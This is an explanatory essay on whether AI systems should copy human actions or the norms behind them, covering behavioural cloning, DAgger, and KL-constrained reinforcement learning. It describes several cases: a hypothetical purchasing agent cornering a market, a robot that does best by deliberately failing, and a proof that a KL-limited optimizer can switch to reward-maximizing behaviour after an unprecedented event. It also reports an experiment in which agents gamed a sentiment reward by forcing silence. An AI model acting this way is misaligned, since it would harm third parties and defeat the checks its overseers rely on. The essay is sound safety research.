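# Imitating human actions versus imitating the norms that generate them

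## Copying actions and copying norms: the two proposals and the question between them

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from records of what people did. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, uses supervised learning to predict the action a person took from the situation they faced. Norm inference often uses the same records, but to identify the standards people were following when they acted. AI safety researchers have proposed both as ways to get an AI system to behave acceptably without first writing down everything people care about, which nobody knows how to do.

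A developer's choice between copying actions and copying norms makes little difference in familiar situations. A system that copies how people queue and one that follows the norm of queueing will both join the back of the line. The choice matters in situations no person has been in, where a system that copies actions has no example to copy and one that follows norms has to work out how an existing norm applies.

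### What there is to copy

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each situation s. A *demonstration* is a recorded example of what a person did in a given situation. The *support* of a set of demonstrations is the set of situations, and of actions in them, to which the demonstrations give positive probability. A situation outside the support is an *uncovered situation*. Such situations are ordinary. For example, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that a robot that recognizes a new cup may still be unable to determine how to grip it.

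Suppose a company's purchasing managers have a norm of asking three suppliers for a price before any large order, but follow it for only 92 of every 100 large orders. An AI system that faithfully copied the distribution of their actions would also break the norm on eight of every 100.

The system could instead copy the norm, "get three quotes for a large order". A *norm* is a shared standard of what one may, must or must not do. The system would then ask for three quotes for every large order, but could choose which suppliers to ask, in what order, and how hard to haggle.

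The system could instead copy the values behind the norm. A *value* is something a person cares about and uses to rank outcomes or actions as better or worse. Presumably the company doesn't want to overpay or have managers give contracts to their relatives. These values still help when only one firm makes a part the company needs, so nobody can get three quotes. The system could ask that firm's other customers what they paid. But the managers never wrote their values down, so somebody has to guess them from the habit of asking for three quotes. If they guess that the managers wanted to look busy, the system will give different advice.

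A training method that aims at one of these three targets may hit another. The online essay *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a flexible model that learns to imitate human decisions should end up with a good approximation of the process behind them, including planning. *What is narrow value learning?*, an essay on what AI systems can learn from human behaviour, goes further and claims that any method that scales to human intelligence will have to infer preferences, perhaps without representing them explicitly.

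Copying actions is attractive because its promise is easy to understand. In *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a "copycat" agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Such an agent won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) dispute six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could pose an extinction risk.

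Christiano himself concluded that the copycat is seriously flawed, because people and machines have different abilities. His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person stacks them in about 3 seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot takes 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can easily knock the pile over. The person wants the robot to stack the blocks, even slowly, but never stacks slowly themselves, so slow stacking never matches what the person did. Failing on purpose matches 5% of the time, so a robot judged only on matching does best by failing every time.

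### How norms differ from values

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, a type of action in a given context, provided that enough people in a community follow the instruction and demand that others in the community follow it too. This demand separates norms from popular habits. Queuing at a counter is a norm because people insist that others do it, while putting milk in coffee is only a habit, since the many people who do it don't insist that others do.

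Values such as fairness or dignity apply to a great many situations, whereas a norm usually applies to only one kind. In the paper, people said what one ought to do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms they gave were specific to the scene.

Norms and values also differ in form. A norm sorts actions into permitted and forbidden, while a value ranks them. If P(s) is the set of actions that a norm permits in situation s, then any policy that puts all its probability inside P(s) complies with the norm. Usually a vast number of policies do, and none of them is the "most norm-abiding". A value picks out a best action, or a few tied for best, and a system that maximizes the value will search for it. Most norms forbid actions, though some require one, as the queue norm does. Norms also vary in strength, since "frowned upon" is weaker than "forbidden". *Requirements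 for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* therefore suggests a scale on which 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed.

Norms belong to groups. A driver living alone on an island could still value getting home safely, but it would make no sense for her to have a norm of keeping left. *Alignment is social*, a talk on what AI developers might learn from human institutions, makes this the main difference between how societies and AI developers approach alignment. Societies get people to act in line with shared classifications of what is acceptable, without giving everyone the same preferences. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, build learning agents on the same idea. An agent joining a group assumes that most others comply with some shared set of norms while pursuing their own desires, and it infers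 the norms from the compliance and violations it observes.

Williams and Gibbs, in the encyclopedia entry *Norms*, treat a norm as a shared definition of desirable behaviour, which no statistical average will give. On this view, copying what people usually do is not enough to capture their norms. *Social Norms* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 report that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone so that nobody would be there to expect a share of the catch. They were avoiding a norm of reciprocity that still influenced them. A system that copied their actions would learn to hunt alone, whereas one that had learned the norm would expect a hunter with company to share, even if the records contained no shared meals.

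Behaviour is an imperfect guide to norms, and people's approval is a patchy one. In a review of *Learning Normativity*, an agenda by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, Jérémy accepts both points but still finds that norms roughly convey what a machine should do. *Learning Normativity* treats norms as a target for AI systems, distinct from imitation and value learning.

### The purchasing agent

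Suppose a company trains an AI system on its human purchasing managers' requests for quotes, counter-offers and signed orders. A manager could handle a few negotiations at a time, but the deployed system can run 10,000 at once.

In one afternoon, this agent can agree to buy every unit of a component that is for sale anywhere, before any seller finds out that the others have sold too. No manager ever did this. The company could then resell the component to its competitors at whatever price it liked.

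Developers already plan for part of this set-up. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave and why, mentions Claude negotiating for one person against an AI agent that negotiates for another. Claude should be honest and considerate towards people on the other side, without representing their interests. This guidance is sensible for one negotiation, but it doesn't obviously settle how to handle 10,000 of them. For cases like that, Anthropic relies mostly on Claude's judgement. It generally prefers cultivating good values to setting strict rules, partly because rules often fail to anticipate every situation.

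The records contain no case of a manager buying up a whole market. Managers may have thought it was wrong, or expected others in the trade to think so, or they may have been unable to do it with one telephone and a fixed budget. The records would look the same in each case. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* describes the general problem that when people comply with a prohibition, there is typically no behaviour to observe.

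*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that separates what characters would not do from what they could not do. It puts an AI newcomer into a simulated café or shop where the other characters follow a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by. Any character, including the newcomer, can physically break the norm, but whoever does so gets a red "X" that everyone can see. At least one of the other characters breaks it during the 200 steps of learning. Even with this help, the strongest language model tested finished its task without a violation in only 55.3% of the test episodes. The models sometimes corrected themselves after getting a red X, but learned little from seeing other characters get one. The models tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models may do better. The purchasing agent has a harder task because its records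 contain no attempt to buy up a market, and therefore no example of anyone being sanctioned for trying.

### Four readings of "human-like plan"

One might hope to keep the purchasing agent safe by insisting that its plans be human-like. This needn't mean that the agent thinks the way a person does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that what matters is the behaviour of the system as a whole, and whether it departs from human behaviour in practice and in catastrophic ways, rather than the machinery underneath. But even for behaviour alone, "human-like plan" has at least four readings:

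1. A *likely plan* is one that has high probability under the records.
2. A *stand-in plan* is what a given person, say the company's most senior buyer, would do in the agent's position.
3. A *norm-abiding plan* keeps to the norms that people hold each other to.
4. An *approved plan* is one that people would approve of on reflection, once they understood it and had time to think.

The first case is an ordinary purchase. The company needs 400 valves by March. The agent asks three suppliers for a price, bargains honestly, and takes the cheapest offer that will arrive on time. The records contain many such deals, the senior buyer would do the same, the deal breaks no norm, and probably no one would object to it on reflection. A developer who tested the agent only on orders like this could not tell which of the four kinds of plan it was producing.

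Now give the agent its 10,000 negotiations and the chance to buy every valve on the market.

One can estimate from records how likely a plan is in a situation by dividing the number of times people followed the plan there by the number of times they were in the situation. This doesn't work for the plan of buying them all, because the records contain no case of that situation, so the estimate is zero divided by zero. If one looks at each negotiation separately instead, every purchase seems normal, even though the ten thousand purchases together form a plan that no manager ever made.

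The stand-in plan depends on who the stand-in is. Christiano suggests picturing the user operating the AI by remote control, with the same outputs available to both. The senior buyer might call the legal department, while a colleague whose bonus depends on the profit margin might buy the lot. Nobody has observed either of them in that position. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post about the safety of human imitations, shares the worry that people are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case imitations of them aren't either. Running 10,000 negotiations at once for a year may also change the buyer's values. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on inferring what humans care about, one participant objects that someone with different life experiences ends up with different values.

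Anthropic uses a version of the stand-in test when it explains that Claude should respect human oversight because this is "what a good person would do if they were in Claude's position". Specifying a "good" person means choosing the stand-in by their values, which brings the test much closer to asking for an approved plan.

The agent can buy every valve without lying to anyone or breaking a contract, so the plan violates the managers' norms only if one of them forbids taking the entire supply. Those norms developed among people who could never have done that. The managers may have bought only what the company needed because of a norm, or just because of the budget. Competition law might prohibit the scheme in some countries, but the purchasing records might contain no evidence of that. If no norm forbids buying everything, then the norms permit it along with thousands of less extreme plans,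 and they provide no reason to prefer the less extreme ones.

Approval on reflection seems to give the clearest answer, since most people would presumably object once hospitals had to pay triple for a valve. It is also the hardest of the four to check. *What is narrow value learning?* notes that people haven't yet developed the criteria by which they would judge situations they haven't seen. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith thinks there may often be no objectively correct way to extend a moral concept to a new case, but that people can still care a great deal about having it done their way. He therefore asks AI systems for "human-like" philosophy rather than "correct" philosophy. He also accepts that different people may extend the same concept differently even after reflection. The valve sellers and the company's shareholders might be an example.

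### The question

*Value learning* means inferring what people value and using the result to choose actions. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes an ambitious form in which the system learns an explicit utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, that captures what humans care about, and can then do better for people than they could do for themselves. Norm inference looked more modest. But copying actions gives the purchasing agent no guidance in situations its records don't cover, and copying norms seems to help only after someone has judged why the managers held back and what their norms were for. If that judgement is itself an inference about values, is safe generalization just value learning?

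## What behavioural cloning learns and where its training signal ends

To clone a person's behaviour, a developer picks a family of policies, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters, and searches for the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists simplicity as the method's first advantage. The policy maps situations directly to actions, so nobody has to work out what the person was trying to achieve.

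### The objective

Let d(s) be the share of the demonstrator's time spent in situation s, and let π_E be the demonstrator's own policy. Cloning looks for the policy π with the smallest loss:

L(π) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π_E(a | s) × [−ln π(a | s)]

This is the negative log-probability that π gives to the demonstrated action, averaged over the situations the demonstrator visits. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) derives it from the probability that the policy would choose all the recorded actions, which is a product with one factor per action. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign makes a lower number mean a better fit. Nobody knows d or π_E exactly, so in practice the developer averages over the recorded pairs. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that language models learn to predict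 text with the same objective, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

The purchasing managers ask for three quotes on 92 of every 100 large orders. A policy that asks for three quotes with probability 0.92 has a loss of about 0.279. A stricter policy that asks with probability 0.99 has a higher loss, about 0.378. A policy that always asks has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to the managers not asking, which happens on 8 of every 100 orders. The loss is lowest when the policy reproduces the managers' habits exactly, including their lapses.

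Let s* be the situation in which the purchasing agent is running 10,000 negotiations and could buy every valve on the market. No manager ever faced this situation, so d(s*) = 0, and the term for s* drops out of the sum whatever the policy would do. Suppose policies A and B behave identically in every situation the managers faced, but in s*, A buys the 400 valves the company needs and B buys every valve on the market. Their losses are equal, so the objective does not favour A over B.

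Developers normally test a policy on records they kept out of training, but this doesn't reveal the problem, because those records come from the same managers and also give s* zero weight. Collecting more records doesn't help either. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, point out that if the situations the expert faces in training and in deployment don't overlap, even infinitely many demonstrations can't determine what the expert would do in deployment. The network will still output something in s*, but the demonstrations don't constrain that output.

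A cloned policy can end up in situations its training data doesn't cover because of its own small errors, or because the world or its capabilities change.

### Drifting off the demonstrated path

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a car that learns from human drivers to stop at yellow lights. In the records, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking now, so the car learns to predict braking from its own previous action. When it brakes once by mistake on the road, it keeps braking because its previous action was to brake.

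Researchers call this mismatch between the situations in training and those in deployment *covariate shift*. It arises because a policy's actions affect what it sees next. A supervised learner that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because a wrong label doesn't change which photograph comes next.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a worst-case bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε, averaged over the situations *the expert* visits. Then the policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

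With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy copies the expert 99.9% of the time, and the bound on the extra cost is 10, out of a possible 100. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, and every step after a mistake goes wrong, the extra cost is about 4.9. It reaches the full 10 if all the mistakes fall on the first step. One run in ten then goes wrong immediately and incurs the maximum cost of 100, while the policy's error rate averaged over the run is still 0.001. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

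Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works like this:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the purchasing agent orders 400 boxes of valves instead of 400 valves, and the puzzled supplier emails back. The managers never made this mistake, so their records contain no such email. DAgger would show the email to a manager, who could easily say how to answer it.

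The improvement comes from measuring errors in the situations the policy itself reaches. If its error rate there is ε, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When mistakes are easy to fix, u is around 1, and the example's bound falls from 10 to 0.1. When a single mistake ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again.

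DAgger's own guarantee is a little weaker than this. It adds a constant that doesn't grow with T, and its ε is the error of the best available policy on the situations that came up during training. Gao and colleagues caution that the guarantee depends on a low error being achievable in those situations and doesn't ensure good performance from a finite amount of data. DAgger also takes a lot of the expert's time. Some later versions need the expert's help only in situations that look novel or risky, and others let the person take over when the robot struggles.

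### How bad the drift is in practice

Foster and colleagues showed that the standard view of cloning, held for over a decade, was too pessimistic. On that view, cloning suffers from compounding error, and consulting the expert during training cures it. They measured the chance that the imitator and expert disagree *anywhere* in a whole run, rather than the error rate at each step. Until the first disagreement both face the same situations, so this chance is the same whether measured on the expert's runs or the imitator's. If the chance is 0.001 and each step is scored from 0 to 1, the imitator's expected total score over 100 steps is at most 0.1 below the expert's.

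The older bound still holds, but Foster and colleagues showed that cloning with the log loss can make this whole-run chance small using a number of demonstrations that doesn't grow with the length of the task. They also proved that, without further assumptions, no method that queries the expert can do better in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the imitator didn't get noticeably worse relative to the expert as tasks got longer. It did get worse when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complicated policy.

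These results require the policy to use the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do, and the strongest version also requires the expert to behave deterministically. Most importantly, the family of candidate policies must contain the expert's own policy. This is easy to arrange when the expert is another neural network, as it was in these experiments, but hard when the expert is a purchasing manager who remembers a phone call that isn't in the records. Spencer and colleagues similarly concluded in 2021 that if the learner can't represent the expert's policy and the expert never visits some situations, compounding error is unavoidable without further input from the expert.

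*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner that can query the expert along its own path only needs to be able to represent the expert's value function, not the expert's policy. The value function gives the total reward to expect from each action if the expert takes over afterwards. ("Value" here means expected reward, not something a person cares about.) It can be much simpler than the policy, since an expert may have elaborate habits about choices that don't affect the result. Viano and colleagues also proved that, in general, being able to represent the value function isn't enough for a learner that has only demonstrations. In their tests, querying the expert helped most when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

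Robots bring a further difficulty because their actions are continuous. A policy that chooses between "brake" and "don't brake" can match the expert exactly, but a policy that sets a steering angle will almost always be off by a fraction of a degree. Foster and colleagues' guarantee needs exact matches, at least most of the time. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) presents control problems in which any smooth, simple imitator's error in deployment grows at least in proportion to 1.05 to the power of the number of steps, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 131. The error grows this way even though the systems are stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away quickly. It does so because the learner doesn't know exactly how the system responds to its actions, and a policy that steadies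 one plausible system destabilizes another.

This is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues' walking figure also had continuous actions but showed no such exponential growth in error. Robotics engineers also have workable fixes, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two of them. In the first, the policy commits to a short sequence of actions at a time, which prevents the exponential growth if the system is stable without feedback. In the second, engineers add random noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the demonstrations show the expert recovering from small disturbances. The second fix also works in some systems that aren't stable without feedback, and it doesn't require going back to the expert afterwards.

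Drift is a real but tractable problem. The remedies all depend on someone who knows what to do near the demonstrated path. A driver, for example, knows how to steer back from the edge of the road, even if the original recordings never show it.

### When the world or the agent's powers change

Goel and colleagues imagine a self-driving car trained only on dry, sunny roads that then drives in a blizzard. Even if it copied its demonstrators perfectly, it could still crash because the tyres no longer grip as they did in training. The blizzard created these unfamiliar conditions, rather than any earlier error by the car. Behavioural cloning's guarantees assume that actions have the same effects in deployment as in training, so they don't cover this case.

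They propose a policy that keeps a small panel of alternative policies, all of which fit the training data, and acts only while the whole panel agrees with its next action. At the first disagreement it stops, which for the car means pulling over. Goel and colleagues proved that such a policy can do about as well as the expert in new conditions until it stops, while stopping only rarely in familiar ones. But to choose the panel, the method needs recordings of the same expert in the new conditions, such as dashcam footage that shows where a driver went but not how they steered. Somebody could collect that footage for the blizzard.

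Nobody could collect it for the purchasing agent. Also, if the agent's input shows only one negotiation at a time, the panel agrees on every purchase and the agent never stops.

DAgger doesn't help here either. A manager who answers a DAgger query about a puzzled email uses an existing skill. The company's senior buyer could read a summary of the 10,000 negotiations and say what she would do, but she has no practice at cornering markets or at declining to. She would have to form an opinion on the spot, perhaps a wise one, by thinking about what the company wants and what its suppliers would consider fair. That is a judgement about norms and values, and copying actions was attractive because nobody would have to make one. DAgger also lets the learner act first and collects the expert's answers afterwards. That was fine for Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros., the video games on which Ross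 and colleagues tested it, but the company can't restart the valve market as it could a game.

### The robot that does best by failing

Imitation can go wrong even on a familiar task if the agent's abilities differ from the human's. Christiano's block-stacking robot, for example, can match the human's failures but not the speed of their successes. In *Against mimicry*, he lists KL divergence among the measures on which the robot does best by always failing. He doesn't include the calculation, which is short.

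KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If r(x) is the robot's probability of outcome x and h(x) is the human's, then

KL(robot‖human) = Σₓ r(x) ln [r(x) / h(x)]

| Outcome | Human | Robot that always fails | Robot that always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks in 3 seconds | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Stacks in 10 seconds | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Knocks the pile over | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
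| KL(robot‖human) | | ln 20 ≈ 3.0 | infinite |

A robot that always fails scores ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A robot that always succeeds slowly scores infinity, because the human never does that. A robot that failed 999,999 times and slowly stacked the blocks once would also score infinity.

This result doesn't depend on the divergence being infinite. Suppose the human stacks the blocks slowly once in a million attempts. A robot that always stacks slowly then has a divergence of about 13.8 nats, still far more than a robot that always fails. The robot that minimizes the divergence stacks the blocks about once in every 50,000 attempts.

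KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the direction matters. KL(robot‖human) is called the reverse direction, and *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies policies that learn from a teacher by minimizing it. The cloning loss instead equals KL(human‖robot) plus a constant. This divergence is infinite for every policy the robot can carry out, because the robot can never perform the human's usual action. The loss is therefore the same for failure and slow success. If the robot's network still keeps a tiny fixed probability on the fast stack, the loss is again lowest when all the remaining probability goes to failing.

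The result changes completely if the records contain only "stacked" or "knocked over", without the time. Always stacking then has a loss of ln(1/0.95), about 0.05 nats, while always failing still has a loss of about 3. The only change is which of the human's actions count as the same action. Choosing the better description requires knowing that the human wanted the blocks stacked and didn't much care how long it took. In a stacking race, the time would matter most. So even for an ordinary task in a situation the demonstrations cover, a learner whose abilities differ from the human's needs to know what the action was for.

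Christiano gives a similar example in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay on Arbital. An agent learns a video game by trying to fool a classifier that tells human players from machines. Humans sometimes collect a star, which the agent can't learn to do, so the classifier may learn to label anyone who collects a star as human. The agent then spends its time trying to collect stars and scores badly, though it could have scored as well as the humans by other means. Christiano suggests that the human find out what distinguishes them from the agent, stop collecting stars, and demonstrate a good game that the agent is able to play.

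Christiano also replies to the worry that an imitator can never do better than the person it copies. He suggests that the AI could imitate a human who has help from an AI. A person might direct one system that carries out basic movements, and records of the two working together would train another system to do the whole job. In the block example, the person would tell the robot's own arm where to go, so the demonstrations would show successful stacks that take 10 seconds, which the robot can match. He thinks demonstrators with this kind of help could perform far beyond human level.

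The reply works well for blocks. For the purchasing agent, it would mean giving a manager an assistant that can run 10,000 negotiations and recording what the two of them do. That would bring s* inside the support, with a person present the first time anyone could buy every valve. But the manager, like the senior buyer, would have no precedent to follow, and whatever she decided would become the behaviour to copy.

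Christiano doesn't think imitation can guarantee that an agent "won't do anything I wouldn't do", or that people should want such a guarantee. The obvious alternative is to have the AI maximize something, such as a goal inferred from the human's behaviour or a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the behaviour the human intended. He considers this sensible and the only response people really understand so far, but he would still like to repair direct imitation because maximizing has its own dangers.

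## What an imitator does in a situation the data do not cover

The managers' records don't determine what the purchasing agent does in s*, where it could buy the whole market, so its action there depends on the learner's *prior*. The prior is how much weight the learner gives each possible policy before it sees any data. A neural network's prior is implicit in its architecture and training procedure, and a language model also relies on what it learned in pretraining. Nobody can write such a prior down, so theorists study an idealized imitator whose prior is explicit.

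### A mixture of hypotheses

A Bayesian imitator starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which is a complete policy that the demonstrator might be following. Each hypothesis has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. Its own policy, written ξ, is the weighted average of the hypotheses:

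ξ(a | h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) ν(a | h)

Here h is the history so far, ν is a hypothesis, and w(ν | h) is its current weight.

The usual idealization for the prior is Solomonoff induction. It includes every policy a computer program can carry out and gives a policy whose program is n bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. This is a version of Occam's razor, since each extra bit of code halves the weight.

Policies A and B differ only in s*, where A buys 400 valves and B buys every valve on the market. If B's program is ten bits longer, A starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times B's weight. Every record then multiplies both weights by the same number, so the ratio is still 1,024 after a billion records. If A and B were the only hypotheses, the imitator would buy every valve on the market with probability 1/1,025 the first time it could. The ratio would change only if the imitator saw what a manager does in s*.

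Odds of a thousand to one are fairly comforting if the imitator just samples its actions from ξ, but less so if something is searching for B.

### Tying an optimizer to an imitator

Developers usually want an imitator to do better than the people it copies, so they train it further with reinforcement learning to earn more reward. Because the reward never captures exactly what they want, they commonly limit how far the trained agent can move from the original imitator, as measured by KL(agent‖imitator). Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this limit can be very weak in new situations when the imitator is Bayesian.

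Part of the problem is that closeness in KL divergence isn't transitive. Suppose a manager would never buy the whole market, but her imitator would do so 1% of the time. KL(manager‖imitator) is only about 0.01 nats, so the imitator is a good one. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the manager, because it sometimes does something she never would. Training on records makes the imitator close to the manager, and the safeguard keeps the agent close to the imitator, but neither keeps the agent close to the manager.

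The paper's main theorem is about what happens after an unprecedented event. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let U be the reward the agent maximizes. Then some policy earns nearly the highest reward the agent could expect, and its divergence from the imitator is at most

Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(c) + d bits

K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something. The number c sets how close to the maximum the policy has to come. The constant d covers a small amount of fixed code, such as a search procedure and Bayes' rule. (A bit is about 0.69 nats.)

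The proof generalizes the example of A and B:

1. Take any hypothesis ν about the demonstrator and write a variant of it that does what ν does until E has happened, and from then on pursues U.
2. The variant needs at most Δ extra bits of code, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν.
3. Until E happens, ν and its variant give the same probability to every action, so the records leave the ratio of their weights unchanged.
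4. Every hypothesis has such a variant. When E happens, the variants together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and they all switch to the same near-optimal policy.
5. The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so it is at most Δ bits.

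Suppose Δ is 300 bits, or about 208 nats. This total covers the rest of the agent's life, so over a million actions it averages only 0.0002 nats per action. Most of it comes from the switch, because once the agent has taken a few actions that only the variants make likely, their share of the mixture grows and the imitator itself predicts more of the same.

For an imitator without an optimizer attached, the same 300 bits guarantee only that the chance of switching is at least 2⁻³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁹⁰. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect trouble from plain sampling, and Cohen and colleagues agree that simple, inhuman behaviour is fairly unlikely in that case. An optimizer, however, searches for whatever earns the most reward within its limit, no matter how rarely the imitator would do it.

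For the purchasing agent, E could be "more than 1,000 negotiations are open" and U could be profit, both of which are easy to describe. The agent could imitate the managers perfectly until E happened, using none of its KL allowance, and then use the allowance to corner the market. It could do this even if every manager whose records it learned from would have refused.

More records barely help. The number of records doesn't appear in the bound. A longer history does use up the simple events, so the next unprecedented one takes more code to describe, but the increase is very slow. For example, the event "this is step number T" first happens at step T and takes only as many bits to describe as T itself, and some enormous numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than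 any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Whether this is dangerous depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is bad for people, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the process that assigns it, and that the agent is clever enough to notice. Changing the distance measure doesn't obviously help. With total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between probabilities, they show that the only actions a constrained agent takes more often than its base policy are reward-maximizing ones, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out anything the base policy would never do.

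### The silent teacher

No one can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's lines and a reinforcement learning agent wrote the teacher's. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the score as its reward. Mixtral also served as the imitator, and the agent had a fixed budget of either 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence from it for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text).

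An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5. Empty replies are short, so many of them fit into one conversation, each with its own reward. The agents with a limit of 20 nats learned to say nothing, after which the student said nothing either. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more rewards. The 10-nat limit was too low for all of this, but the agents under it used almost all their nats to move towards silence and partly got there. Both groups used most of their nats in the first few replies, much like the one-off use of nats in the proof.

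Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total divergence budget the same, which halved the budget per token. The agents gave empty replies about as often as before when the total budget was 10 nats, and more often when it was 20. A small divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that an agent still behaves like its base model.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the original Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat agents in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agents in 88.7%. It also rated Mixtral more complex and unpredictable in 71% and 96% of pairs, respectively.

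An agent has a divergence of 10 nats from its base model if it always does something the base model does once in every e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If so, Mixtral overestimates how often teachers stay silent, and the agent exploited that error. This is plausible but not certain, because web text also includes blank worksheets and forms, where one speaker's name follows another with nothing in between. Some of the probability Mixtral gives to silence may therefore be accurate imitation.

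The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which was discarded because the agent hadn't learned to earn much reward. Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator, and the agent didn't need an unprecedented event to change its behaviour. Silence is also simple for reasons other than maximizing reward, so the experiment didn't test the theorem's premise that near-optimal policies have short descriptions. It does show that an optimizer can push an imitator into simple, unhelpful behaviour with a small KL budget.

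*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different mathematical model: low training loss doesn't guarantee accurate predictions on the rare branches that a planner may choose. In one example, a predictor is wrong about only one string of actions, so its average error is tiny, but the planner picks that string. The paper says its results don't explain how any trained network behaves.

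### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues' proposed fix builds on Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Instead of averaging its hypotheses, this *pessimistic imitator* works as follows:

1. Rank the hypotheses by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. These are the credible hypotheses.
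2. Give each action the *lowest* probability that any credible hypothesis gives it.
3. If the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, let the demonstrator choose the action, and learn from the choice.

Suppose two hypotheses are credible, and the imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that either hypothesis gives it. For an ordinary large order, one hypothesis gives a 92% chance that the manager gets three quotes, and the other gives 90%. The imitator therefore gets three quotes with probability 0.90, skips them with probability 0.08, and consults the manager with the remaining probability of 0.02. In s*, the manager buys 400 valves under one hypothesis and all of them under the other. The lowest probability for each action is then zero, so the imitator always consults her and, unlike DAgger, does so before it acts.

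If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true policy stays among the credible hypotheses forever. As long as it does, the lowest probability these hypotheses assign to an action can't exceed the demonstrator's own probability of taking it, so the imitator never chooses an action that the demonstrator would never take. The imitator also needs less help over time, because the cubes of its probabilities of consulting the demonstrator have a finite sum over all time. The probability of consulting can therefore exceed 10%, say, at only finitely many steps.

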